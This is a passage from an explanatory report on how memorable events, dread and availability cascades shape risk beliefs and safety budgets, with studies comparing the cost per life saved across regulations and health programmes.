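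Legislation will be a better test of Olson's theory than the elections, because a lobby's advantage is greatest over details that few voters follow. Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards and mandatory testing early in 2027, partly because its members now fear the industry's money less. Such a law would count against the theory if it stayed strong despite lobbying over its definitions, exemptions and enforcement budget. If lobbyists weakened it after the public stopped paying attention, the theory would still stand, even though the industry lost at the polls.

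## How memorable events shape beliefs and budgets

The efficiency argument also requires beliefs about danger to be about as accurate as the evidence allows, or at least to improve with experience. But psychologists have found that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. This can systematically distort beliefs about danger, because a frightening event from last week's news is easier to think of than a worse one that nobody has ever seen.

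### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. In another experiment, people heard a list naming 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

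The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember. It misleads people when fame, horror or news coverage makes an example memorable. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the shortcut also affects judgments about events with no useful track record. People try to imagine how such an event could happen, and if no plausible story comes to mind, they treat it as nearly impossible. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely to viewers, although a film is not evidence. They offered this as an everyday observation and did not test it.

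Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied the idea to causes of death. They told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked it to estimate the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. They also counted the deaths that a local Oregon newspaper reported on 184 days.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
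|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, perhaps only because they avoided extreme numbers. But their estimate for homicide was about twice what that general tendency would predict, and their estimate for diabetes was only a third of what it would predict. Homicide killed fewer people than suicide, yet the newspaper reported almost ten times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide. In a later experiment, warning people about the effects of publicity and memorable examples did not make their answers more accurate.

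A recent reanalysis weakens the conclusion that people copy the bias in the news. *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds* (Pachur, 2024) combined the original data with later replications. Newspapers consistently gave too much space to dramatic deaths, but the tendency to overestimate those deaths did not hold up across the replications.

The overestimates of rare causes don't necessarily mean that societies spend too much on rare disasters, because the researchers gave people a list of dangers to consider, all of which had killed someone. A legislature has no such list and makes no estimate of a danger that nobody brings up.

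### How fear spreads

If people made these mistakes independently, many might cancel out. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how people can instead come to share the same mistake. Suppose someone says on television that a chemical is poisoning children. Viewers who know nothing about the chemical believe the claim because the speaker seems convinced. Their friends then take the number of worried people as evidence, although most of those people know no more than they do.

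Other people doubt the claim but keep quiet because they don't want to seem indifferent to sick children. As a result, everyone hears more alarm and less disagreement. Examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems greater, which persuades more people to speak up about it. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade. Activists, companies and officials can start or sustain one by keeping striking examples in the news.

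People often have sensible reasons to join a cascade, such as learning from others or protecting their reputations. The result can also be good, and Kuran and Sunstein include the American civil rights movement among their examples. But a cascade can spread a false belief as easily as a true one, because most people who join it have not checked the original claim.

Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. Builders later put up more than 200 houses around it. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and newspapers reported burned children and black sludge. In early 1978 the EPA confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but said they were not a threat.

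Residents compared test results that nobody had explained to them, and each family's worry added to the others'. Lois Gibbs, who led the homeowners' association, went door to door and later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. People who urged caution risked accusations of a cover-up. The governor was in a close race for re-election, and residents shouted at him that he was killing their children. He agreed to relocate 239 families. In May 1980, the day after residents held two EPA officials hostage, President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700.

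Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up old waste sites, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the same money could have saved many more lives if the government had spent it on other risks.

They say no one has proven that Love Canal was ever a significant danger to anyone. Reviewers discredited two of the most alarming studies, including one that reported damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and follow-up studies by the state found no unusual pattern of illness. But Vianna and Polan (1984), in *Incidence of Low Birth Weight Among Love Canal Residents*, found more underweight babies than expected along old drainage channels during the years of dumping. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1983 that the available data could not show whether the area was safe to live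 in. A population of a few hundred families is also too small to reveal a modest increase in a rare cancer.

At Love Canal, then, the government committed money before it knew how great the danger was, partly because of studies that failed review. Nobody has shown that the site was harmless, so it is a poor example of panic over a harmless site.

### When the odds stop mattering

People can also know the probability of a disaster and pay little attention to it. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, distinguishes this from availability. A vivid example may make a plague seem more likely than it is, which is an availability error, or so frightening that people stop caring how likely it is, which is probability neglect. A reliable figure might calm someone who has overestimated the chance of a plague, but it will do little for someone who is only thinking about how terrible a plague would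 be.

Sunstein describes a study in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a $20 penalty or of a painful electric shock. The typical offer to avoid the penalty rose from $1 to $18 when its probability rose from 1 to 99 per cent. For the shock, the same change in probability raised the offer only from $7 to $10.

In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009), Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked 67 Harvard law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one probability and either a plain or a gruesome description of the cancer. The table gives the average offers.

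| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $212 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |

Students offered about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large when the description was plain, but nearly the same amount for both risks when it was gruesome. An economist who calculated the value of a statistical life from the offers that followed the gruesome description would get $212 million for the smaller risk and $25 million for the larger one.

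Each group had between 13 and 20 students, and none of them had to pay what they offered. An earlier version of the experiment, with 83 students in Chicago, produced a weaker result. The average offer for the gruesome cancer rose from $133 to $241, and the difference between the two descriptions' effects could have been due to chance. Both experiments provide clearer evidence that offers rise much less than the risk does, even with a plain description.

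The probabilities of catastrophic risks may differ by a factor of a hundred or more, but if voters react mainly to how bad a disaster would be, they may want to spend about as much on a remote one as on a likely one. They may also ignore a danger if its probability sounds small enough. In one study that Sunstein cites, people learned that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt.

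### News coverage and disaster relief

All of this evidence except Love Canal concerns individuals, and officials with good advisers might do better. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) tested this in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* by studying the American government's response to about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. Big disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so a simple correlation between the two would not show that coverage affects aid. They needed something that affected coverage but was unrelated to how much help the victims needed.

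Eisensee and Strömberg found that disasters were less likely to get American relief when other big stories, such as the Olympic Games, crowded them out of television news. They estimated that a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one at an ordinary time. The type of disaster mattered even more for coverage. A food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of appearing on the news as a volcanic eruption that killed one.

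The study is strong evidence that publicity changes what governments do, since the Olympics don't affect how much help earthquake victims need. It is weaker evidence about what officials believed, because they may have known how bad a disaster was and still sent aid only when voters were paying attention. In that case, the failure was political. The study covers relief after a disaster, so it doesn't show whether the government spends the right amount on prevention.

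### Can fading concern be rational?

Spending more after a disaster can be reasonable. If a country has good reason to think a plague is more likely than it used to believe, it should spend more. How long the concern lasts helps distinguish learning from bias. A careful learner's concern should last because the new evidence remains relevant. If concern fades although nobody has discovered anything reassuring, a temporary rise in attention explains the extra spending better than learning does.

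Flood insurance is a good test because American communities have decades of flood records and the government doesn't raise premiums for homes that have flooded. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) examined insurance sales from 1980 to 2007. The number of policies per person rose by 9 per cent after a large flood, then steadily declined. Nine years after the flood, the effect was no longer detectable. When a second flood hit the same community, the pattern repeated.

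Years without floods are also evidence, so some decline is reasonable. To work out how much, Gallagher used a standard model of learning in which

estimated yearly chance = (past floods + a) ÷ (years of records + a + b)

where a and b stand for what people believed before they saw any records. With long records they matter little, so this example leaves them out. Two towns have each had five floods in 50 years. One of them floods again in the next year, and then both have nine dry years.

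| | Town that flooded again | Town that stayed dry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After year 51 | 6 ÷ 51 = 11.8% | 5 ÷ 51 = 9.8% | 2.0 points |
| After year 60 | 6 ÷ 60 = 10.0% | 5 ÷ 60 = 8.3% | 1.7 points |

Careful residents of both towns become less worried during the dry years, but most of the difference between the towns remains. In Gallagher's data, the difference disappeared, which is closer to what would happen if residents remembered only the last ten years. A single flood would raise their estimate by ten percentage points, and the increase would disappear entirely after ten years.

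Gallagher concludes that people learn from floods but forget older ones or never hear about them, and acknowledges that the availability heuristic would also fit the data. Newcomers may be part of the explanation, because insurance sales fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. But this explanation would also suggest that counties with more people moving in react more strongly to floods, and they did not.

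Television seems to matter too, because sales also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area, though only by about a third as much. The increase was no larger in communities close to the flood or with a similar history of flooding, where the news should have been more informative. The American Economic Association (2016) takes this as a sign that people respond more to attention than to a careful estimate of their risk. Whether people forget, never knew or judge by vivid images makes little difference to the efficiency argument, because in each case their beliefs are less accurate than the records allow.

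The study does not show how much insurance people should have. Premiums were 30 to 40 per cent higher than the expected damage, so some households may have been right to cancel. But the ideal amount can't have risen and fallen with the news unless the risk did too.

The test is less reliable when a response lasts, because a lasting response can still rest on a mistake. In 1987 and 1988 polls, Americans still ranked hazardous waste as their top environmental worry, long after reviewers had rejected some of the evidence from Love Canal. A cascade can lead to a law, which then creates an agency, contractors and annual budgets that outlast the original fear. A lasting response counts as learning only if it lasts because the evidence for it has held up.

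### What happened after SARS, Ebola and Covid

Pandemic funding has mostly followed the same pattern as flood insurance. SARS, a new coronavirus, killed 774 people in 2003 before health workers contained it, and interest in coronavirus vaccines soon faded. Researchers in Texas had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by about 2016 but couldn't find funding for them.

In 2005 a strain of bird flu that had killed fewer than a hundred people worldwide caused another alarm. President George W. Bush, who had read a history of the 1918 influenza that summer, asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and it provided about $6 billion. Preparing before a pandemic began showed foresight, but a vivid book about an old disaster seems to have helped. The funding did not last, and annual federal grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million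 in 2020.

In December 2014, after Ebola had spread through West Africa, Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency money. Some of it paid for American experts to help other countries detect outbreaks. By early 2018 that money was running out, and the CDC was preparing to reduce this work from 49 countries to 10. Congress later provided more money, which prevented some of the cuts.

Covid killed more than a million Americans, so it should have had the largest effect. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion programme to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never funded most of it. The ordinary budget for developing countermeasures and maintaining the national stockpile did grow, from roughly $2.3 billion in fiscal 2020, which Congress approved just before the pandemic, to about $3.2 billion in fiscal 2026. After inflation, that is an increase of perhaps a tenth. The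 White House had requested less for 2026 than the country was spending before Covid, after adjusting for inflation.

Preparation costs most at the beginning, which explains some but not all of the decline in these budgets. A government that has built a vaccine factory doesn't need another one every year, but it still has to restock supplies, and hospitals have to keep training staff. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the government distributed about 85 million respirator masks from its stockpile, and it had replaced few of them when Covid arrived.

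A few quiet years also cannot justify much of the decline. If someone estimates the yearly chance of a pandemic from three in the last hundred years, another five years without one should lower that estimate by only about 5 per cent.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for what happened after Covid, because people still remembered it in 2022. Many Americans were angry about lockdowns and vaccine mandates, and they may have come to distrust the agencies that would spend the money. They could have learned that pandemics are more likely than they had thought and still wanted to give those agencies less. The small lasting increase in the budget is also consistent with some learning, though it is hard to believe that a million deaths justified a change of only a tenth.

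### Recent, remembered and unprecedented disasters

If availability drives budgets, we should expect a recent disaster to attract too much money compared with other dangers, and its funding to fall as the memory fades. We should also expect a disaster that has never happened to get very little, unless something else makes it easy to imagine.

The size of past disasters probably also affects what people prepare for. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing land on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they should worry about. Similarly, a government that has been through Covid may prepare for another pandemic like it and neglect an engineered disease that kills half the people it infects.

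Pandemic funding fits the predictions about recent and remembered disasters fairly well, but nuclear spending fits them less well. Availability may help explain why public fear of nuclear war comes and goes. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, in November 1983, when fear was already high. But few people alive today remember Hiroshima, and the nuclear-armed states still increased spending on their arsenals sharply in 2025. Defence ministries respond to their rivals' weapons regardless of what the public remembers. The United States also began paying to secure Soviet nuclear material in 1991, before any stolen material had caused a disaster.

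AI is the hardest case for a simple availability theory. No AI disaster has killed a large share of any country's population, so the theory predicts that hardly anyone will pay to prevent one. Yet donors' spending on AI safety grew at least fourfold between 2020 and 2025. Chatbots may have made powerful AI easy to imagine, but if a new product counts as a memorable example whenever spending rises, the theory can explain any budget. A fair test would measure publicity separately from spending, as Eisensee and Strömberg did, and check whether spending followed it.

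Most AI safety money also comes from a few donors who deliberately look for dangers that other people overlook. A theory about quick, intuitive judgments may not apply to them. It should apply better to voters and legislators, and governments do spend little on AI safety, as the theory predicts. But they would also spend little if they had studied the danger carefully and concluded that it was small.

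## How much the cost of saving a life varies between programmes

Governments make hundreds of decisions about everyday dangers such as asbestos and unsafe cars, and there is usually an estimate of how many deaths each decision would prevent and at what cost. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* covers 324 regulations that the EPA considered for asbestos, pesticides and four air pollutants alone. There is no comparable record for spending on catastrophic risks.

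If spending is allocated efficiently, saving one more life should cost about the same everywhere, unless people have reasons to pay more to save some lives or prevent some kinds of death. Comparing these costs tests more than government budgets, because firms and their customers pay most of the cost of regulation. If costs vary greatly where the evidence is fairly good, we have little reason to presume that they are even for catastrophes.

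### Morrall's table

In 1986 John Morrall's *A Review of the Record* compared the cost per life saved of 44 federal health and safety rules. Morrall was an economist at the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews new regulations for the White House. Agencies had adopted 26 of the rules, were still considering 10 and had rejected 8. These are some of the adopted rules, from his table *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, with costs in 1984 dollars.

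| Rule | Year | Expected lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering columns that protect drivers in a crash | 1967 | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Limits on chlorine by-products in drinking water | 1979 | 322 | $300,000 |
| Stronger car doors | 1970 | 480 | $1.3 million |
| Asbestos in workplaces | 1972 | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Coke-oven fumes | 1976 | 31 | $61.8 million |
| Arsenic in workplaces | 1978 | 12 | $92.5 million |
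| Ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed | 1979 | 68 | $132 million |

The most expensive adopted rule cost 1,320 times as much per life saved as the cheapest. Agencies screened out some bad ideas, since the median cost per life was $2 million for adopted rules and $289 million for rejected ones. But ten adopted rules cost more than $19 million per life, while the studies Morrall consulted suggested that people would pay $3.3 million on average.

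These are mostly forecasts that agencies made before the rules took effect, and Morrall changed many of them. Where an agency had relied on its highest estimate of a risk, he used a lower one. He often assumed that a safety rule would prevent half of the relevant accidents instead of all of them. He also counted 50 avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one life saved. His adjustment for deaths far in the future later caused the most argument.

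### A cancer death thirty years away

Morrall discounted future costs and benefits by 10 per cent for each year of delay, so a death avoided later counted for less than one avoided today. If a rule's whole cost comes now and its benefit comes t years later, then

cost per life saved = cost × (1 + r)^t ÷ lives saved

where r is the yearly discount rate. Suppose a factory rule costs $10 million today and prevents ten cancer deaths thirty years from now.

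| Discount rate | Deaths avoided, after discounting | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | $1 million |
| 3% | 4.1 | $2.4 million |
| 5% | 2.3 | $4.3 million |
| 10% | 0.6 | $17.4 million |

At Morrall's $3.3 million per life, the rule is well worth its cost without discounting but not at a discount rate of 5 per cent. A rule that prevented ten car deaths this year would cost $1 million per life at any discount rate. Discounting therefore makes cancer rules look worse compared with safety rules. Morrall's main conclusion was that cancer rules were much worse, with a median cost per life 75 times as high. If the typical cancer death was thirty years away, removing the discounting would reduce that ratio to about four.

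In 1998 the law professor Lisa Heinzerling compared Morrall's table with the agencies' estimates and found that his adjustments, above all discounting, had made the costs far higher. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, says that discounting can raise the cost per life of controls on toxic substances by several orders of magnitude. Donohue (1999), in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, says that 22 of the 44 rules were poor value on Morrall's figures. Heinzerling reduced that number to 11 by correcting other problems and to 2 by not discounting at all.

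The figures also changed a lot between Morrall's own studies. In 1981 the policy magazine Regulation reported costs per cancer death that he and Ivy Broder had estimated for several of the same workplace standards.

| Standard | 1981 estimate | 1986 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Under $0.2 million | $7.4 million |
| Acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical | $3.5 million | $37.6 million |
| Coke ovens | $4.5 million | $61.8 million |
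| Arsenic | $20.2 million | $92.5 million |

Inflation explains only a small part of these increases, and discounting may explain much of the rest. However, the rules are in the same order in both columns, so the studies' rankings of value match even though their estimates differ. Discounting also can't easily explain the 440-fold gap in cost per life saved between the drinking-water limits and the DES ban. Both were meant to prevent cancer, so if the delays were similar, discounting raised both costs by a similar factor.

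### Should future deaths count for less?

Morrall argued that it would be absurd to discount costs but not lives, because a rule that saves 100 lives in ten years would then be better than an equally expensive one that saves 99 now. Economists also cite the Keeler–Cretin paradox. Suppose $1 million can save one life today. Invested at 5 per cent, it would grow to about $2 million in fourteen years and could save two lives, if the cost of saving a life did not rise. If future lives count as much as present ones, it is better to wait. The same reasoning will apply in fourteen years, so nobody ever spends the money.

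Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, answers that nobody behaves like this and that the option to wait often doesn't exist. Once workers have breathed asbestos, money spent decades later can't undo the exposure. She also points out that at a 5 per cent discount rate, a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death today, which is awkward for anyone who wants to apply discounting to catastrophes.

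Her objections are strong reasons to doubt high rates and long delays, but they don't show that the rate should be zero. Donohue thought that 10 per cent was too high and that some lower, positive rate was right. The legal scholar Ben Trachtenberg adds that people in rich countries tend to become richer and will probably pay more for safety, so the value of a life should rise over time. If it rises by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the factory rule costs about $2.4 million per life instead of $4.3 million. Agencies have at least become more consistent in how they discount, according to a review of their analyses by the economist Kip Viscusi.

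### Five hundred ways to save a life

Morrall's list left out medicine, which offers many of the cheapest ways to save lives. Tammy Tengs and her colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis included medicine in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), which gathered published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to airline safety. They compared the measures by cost per year of life saved, so preventing the death of a 45-year-old who would have lived to 80 counts as 35 years before discounting.

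Published studies measure costs in different ways, so the team adjusted the estimates to common definitions where it could. It subtracted savings such as avoided medical bills from each measure's cost, converted the result to 1993 dollars, and discounted future costs and years of life by 5 per cent a year. The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. By sector, the medians were $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved.

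Some of this range comes from disagreement between analysts. Heinzerling found two estimates in the list for the same control on arsenic from glass plants, one of $2.3 million per year of life and one of $51 million. Two estimates for banning a type of foam insulation were $11,000 and $220,000. A twentyfold gap between two programmes may therefore mean only that different analysts made the estimates. Thousandfold gaps, which are common in these lists, are much harder to explain this way.

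### Moving the money

In 1996 Tengs and John Graham, the director of the Harvard centre, asked how many more lives the same money could save if it went to the best measures first. They had national figures for 185 of the 587 measures. Tengs explains the method in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a think tank.

The researchers first worked out what the country was spending on each measure. Screening every black newborn for sickle cell anaemia would cost $226,876 a year, and about 80 per cent of these babies were getting the test, so current spending was about $181,500. The researchers asked experts for such percentages where there were no records. They then added up the spending on all the measures, ranked the measures by cost per year of life saved, and reallocated the total in that order, funding each measure fully until the money ran out.

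Tengs illustrates this with ten programmes that together cost $210 million a year and save 7,645 years of life.

| How to spend the same $210 million | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Current pattern | 7,645 |
| Programmes that save the most years of life first | 8,357 |
| Programmes with the lowest total cost first | 8,367 |
| Programmes that reach the most people first | 8,999 |
| Programmes with the lowest cost per year of life first | 9,325 |

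The best order gains 22 per cent here, but the gain across all 185 measures was far larger. The country spent $21.4 billion a year on them and saved about 592,000 years of life, when the same money could have saved 1.23 million. The difference is equivalent to about 60,200 more lives saved a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. This saving is larger than the original spending because some of the unused measures would save more money than they cost.

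### Money that nobody was spending

Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder", and the figure of 60,000 lives became famous as evidence against government regulation. Heinzerling's most damaging objection is that much of the regulation in the data did not exist. Of the 185 measures, 90 were possible EPA controls on toxic substances, and the EPA had put only 11 of them into effect. Tengs said the study had assumed that only 20 of the 185 measures were not in use. The study must therefore have counted money as being spent on at least 59 controls that the EPA never put into effect.

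Asbestos is the clearest case, with bans on 31 products among the 90 controls. The EPA never banned 10 of these products, and a court overturned its ban on the other 21, but Tengs's report still calls the ban on asbestos in vehicle brakes "current practice". Cancelling a measure that nobody is paying for frees no money for anything else.

Tengs (2002) defended the work in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*. According to Heinzerling, the defence was that experts had said some firms adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling doubts that firms would choose to spend millions of dollars per life when most of the benefit goes to other people, and neither Tengs nor Graham told her which controls they had counted or to what extent. Tengs has the weaker case here, because an estimate of voluntary spending on this scale needs evidence that other people can check.

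The error affects at most 19 per cent of the $21.4 billion, since all 139 government regulations in the data cost $4.11 billion a year by Tengs's count. By Heinzerling's own account, more than half of the extra lives saved came from medicine and only about 5 per cent from toxin control. Her objection reduces the figure of 60,000 by an unknown amount, but it weakens Graham's use of the figure more. Reallocating the EPA's effort among its own rules would have produced less than 2 per cent of the gain, and many of the other missed opportunities were ordinary medical ones, such as doctors failing to advise patients to stop smoking.

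It also weakens another of Tengs's findings, that a measure's cost-effectiveness was unrelated to whether anyone used it. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the full list were toxin controls, and no agency had ever required any of the nine. In Morrall's table, the rules that agencies rejected were far more expensive than those they adopted. Regulators avoided many of the worst options, which gives some support to the weak version of the efficiency argument.

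Heinzerling also objects to counting years of life. Before discounting, saving two children who each have 70 years left counts as 140 years, while saving ten 75-year-olds who each have ten years left counts as 100. Tengs replied that five extra years count the same whether a young person or an old one gets them. That is true, but people with only a few years to gain are mostly old or ill, so programmes that protect them will rank lower. Toxin controls score low because cancer tends to kill late in life, so preventing it saves fewer years, and discounting then reduces the value of those years. The count also leaves out damage to wildlife and illnesses that don't kill. Tengs pointed out that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, but measures such as helmet use don't protect rivers, so the omission probably understates the benefits of environmental rules more.

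### Has the spread narrowed?

In *Saving Lives*, Morrall (2003) rejected most of the criticism of his table and extended the table to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001. The cost of saving a life still varied widely, and rules against accidents and heart disease were still better value than rules against cancer.

A very expensive rule may cause more deaths than it prevents, because people who pay for it have less to spend on their own health. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi 2017) estimates that this happens above roughly $100 million per life saved, or about $44 million in 1984 dollars. Five of the adopted rules in Morrall's table cost more than that. All five were cancer rules, so with less discounting some would fall below the threshold. Broughel and Viscusi also found that, on the average estimates, nine recent EPA rules on air pollution each prevented more deaths than they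 caused, though they think those estimates may be too favourable.

The best evidence since 2020 comes from global health rather than American regulation. In Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*, experts estimate that charities differ about a hundredfold, so a million dollars that saves two lives at a good charity could save two hundred at an outstanding one. The article also finds very large differences in measured results for health, education, social policy and greenhouse gas reduction.

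GiveWell currently estimates that distributing malaria nets through one charity prevents the death of a young child for about $7,000. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, about 2,000 times as much. The comparison shows how little it can cost to save a life in poor countries, but it is weak evidence of waste within the American budget, because American officials spend their own citizens' money mainly on their own citizens' safety.

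### Average cost and the next dollar

Nearly all of these figures are averages, but efficiency depends on what the next dollar achieves. Morrall warned about this, using the example of a proposed rule on grain dust, which can explode in storage elevators. The rule would save four lives a year at $2.8 million each, or $11.2 million a year. Most of the lives would be saved at large export elevators, but small country elevators would bear most of the cost. Morrall did not give the exact split, so the one below is invented.

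| | Yearly cost | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export elevators | $2.2 million | 3.5 | $0.6 million |
| Country elevators | $9 million | 0.5 | $18 million |
| Whole rule | $11.2 million | 4 | $2.8 million |

The average makes the rule look reasonable, but the best policy would be to regulate the export elevators and not the country ones. An agency that looked only at the average might adopt the whole rule and waste $9 million a year, or reject it and lose three or four lives.

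A low average cost per life saved can mislead, because the cheap opportunities may already be used up. Safer steering columns saved lives for $100,000 each, but once every new car has one, spending another $100,000 on them saves nobody. Morrall calculated that $1 billion could save 2,000 lives through safety rules or 27 through cancer rules, but noted that this assumed there were more opportunities like the existing ones. Conversely, an expensive programme may have a cheap extension that nobody has tried.

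The totals from the Harvard study show that the average cost of saving a year of life can be far below the cost for the last measure funded. The existing pattern of spending had a low average, about $36,000 per year of life, but it combined measures costing a few hundred dollars per year of life with others costing millions. Under the best pattern, the average would fall to about $17,000, although the last measure funded would still cost about $600,000 per year of life.

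Comparing sickle cell screening with heart transplants comes close to comparing what an extra dollar would buy in each, because a fifth of black newborns were still not being screened. Tengs calculated that screening them would cost $45,000 a year and save 192 years of life. The same $45,000 spent on heart transplants, at $158,000 per year of life, would save about three and a half months. These newborns may be harder to reach than the others, but even if screening them cost a hundred times as much, it would still be far better value than heart transplants.

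### Better spending or less spending?

The cost of saving a life clearly varies between programmes, since the differences are far larger than the disagreements between analysts. This variation shows that money is misallocated only if someone is really spending the money, it could save more lives elsewhere at the margin, and people don't have good reasons to pay more for some kinds of protection. The sickle cell comparison meets the first two conditions, and the Harvard study makes it likely that many others do, even after Heinzerling's corrections. Misallocation would not by itself show that the country spends too much on safety.

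The data don't support the claim that total spending is too high. Nearly half of the adopted rules in Morrall's table cost more per life saved than people seemed willing to pay, but the rules that cost less than $3 million per life accounted for 89 per cent of the lives saved. Some excellent rules had also not been adopted. A rule proposed in 1983 to protect workers who service oil and gas wells would have saved 50 lives a year at $100,000 each, but it had still not been adopted three years later.

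The right total spending also depends on what a life is worth, which a list of costs can't determine. Graham and Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 studies and found that the value chosen seldom changed the verdict on a particular programme, because most programmes were either clearly cheap or clearly expensive. The value chosen affects total spending more. On Tengs's figures, a society willing to pay $600,000 per year of life would spend the full $21.4 billion on the best measures. One willing to pay $100,000 would spend less, but would still save more lives than the existing pattern did.

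In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008), Graham argues against reading the evidence as a case for simply cutting regulation. He writes that the aim should be smarter regulation rather than less of it, and that there are "many more opportunities to save lives". From 2001 to 2006 he ran the White House office that reviews federal rules. It sent weak proposals back to agencies, but it also wrote "prompt letters" urging them to consider new rules, and he says that cost-benefit analysis helped to advance limits on diesel exhaust and pollution from coal plants. He is defending his own record, but his argument fits the data. Cancelling the most expensive rules would save money, but it would save more lives only if someone then spent that money on the cheap measures.

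## Whether those differences follow what people value

A programme with a high cost per life saved may still be worth the money. People may care more about some deaths than others, for example because the victims never agreed to run the risk or because the death is slow and frightening. They may also think it worse when many people die at once. If voters would rather prevent one such death than fifty ordinary ones, spending fifty times as much per life to prevent it matches their preferences.

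*Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs* (Subramanian and Cropper, 2000) explains how to test this defence. If spending is efficient, the ratio between two programmes' marginal costs per life saved should match the rate at which people would trade lives saved by one for lives saved by the other. For example, breast cancer screening for women over 50 cost between $20,000 and $90,000 per year of life saved, while controlling benzene in the air cost about $5 million. Defending that difference requires showing that people value a year of life saved by controlling benzene 55 to 250 times as much as a year saved by screening, although both programmes prevent cancer.

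### Dread and unfamiliarity

The best evidence that people care about more than the number of deaths comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues. When they asked members of the League of Women Voters to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, the members put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Yet the members guessed that nuclear power killed about 20 Americans in an average year, fewer than anything else on the list. They were thinking about a bad year, in which they expected roughly a hundred times as many deaths.

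Slovic's team then had people rate dozens of hazards on 18 characteristics and looked for ratings that rose and fell together. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. Slovic called the first dread, which combines lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when hazards are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. Nuclear weapons score very high on dread and genetic engineering on unfamiliarity, while bicycles score low on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it strictly. Experts' risk ratings followed the yearly death toll much more closely.

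More recent research also suggests that priorities come from values. Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* notes that the United States spends over $100 billion a year fighting terrorism, which kills about as many Americans as lightning and accidents with home appliances. Friedman surveyed 3,000 Americans about a wide range of risks. According to PoliSciData's *Status vs. Facts*, which summarises the results, the danger people perceived correlated at 0.82 with actual mortality, so they knew roughly which risks killed more people. Their judgments about the victims and government's proper role predicted their priorities better than perceived danger did.

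This supports the defence up to a point. A high correlation means people put the risks in roughly the right order, but they could still be wrong by a factor of ten about how far apart the risks are. Ratings and priorities also don't show how many ordinary deaths people would accept to prevent one dreaded death.

### How many lives would people trade?

In *Are Large Differences in “Lifesaving” Costs Justified?*, Mendeloff and Kaplan (1989) asked four groups to rank eight realistic programmes, each preventing deaths from a different hazard. People then said how much more they would spend to prevent a death through one programme than through another. In every group, the median person valued the top programme five to six times as much as the bottom one.

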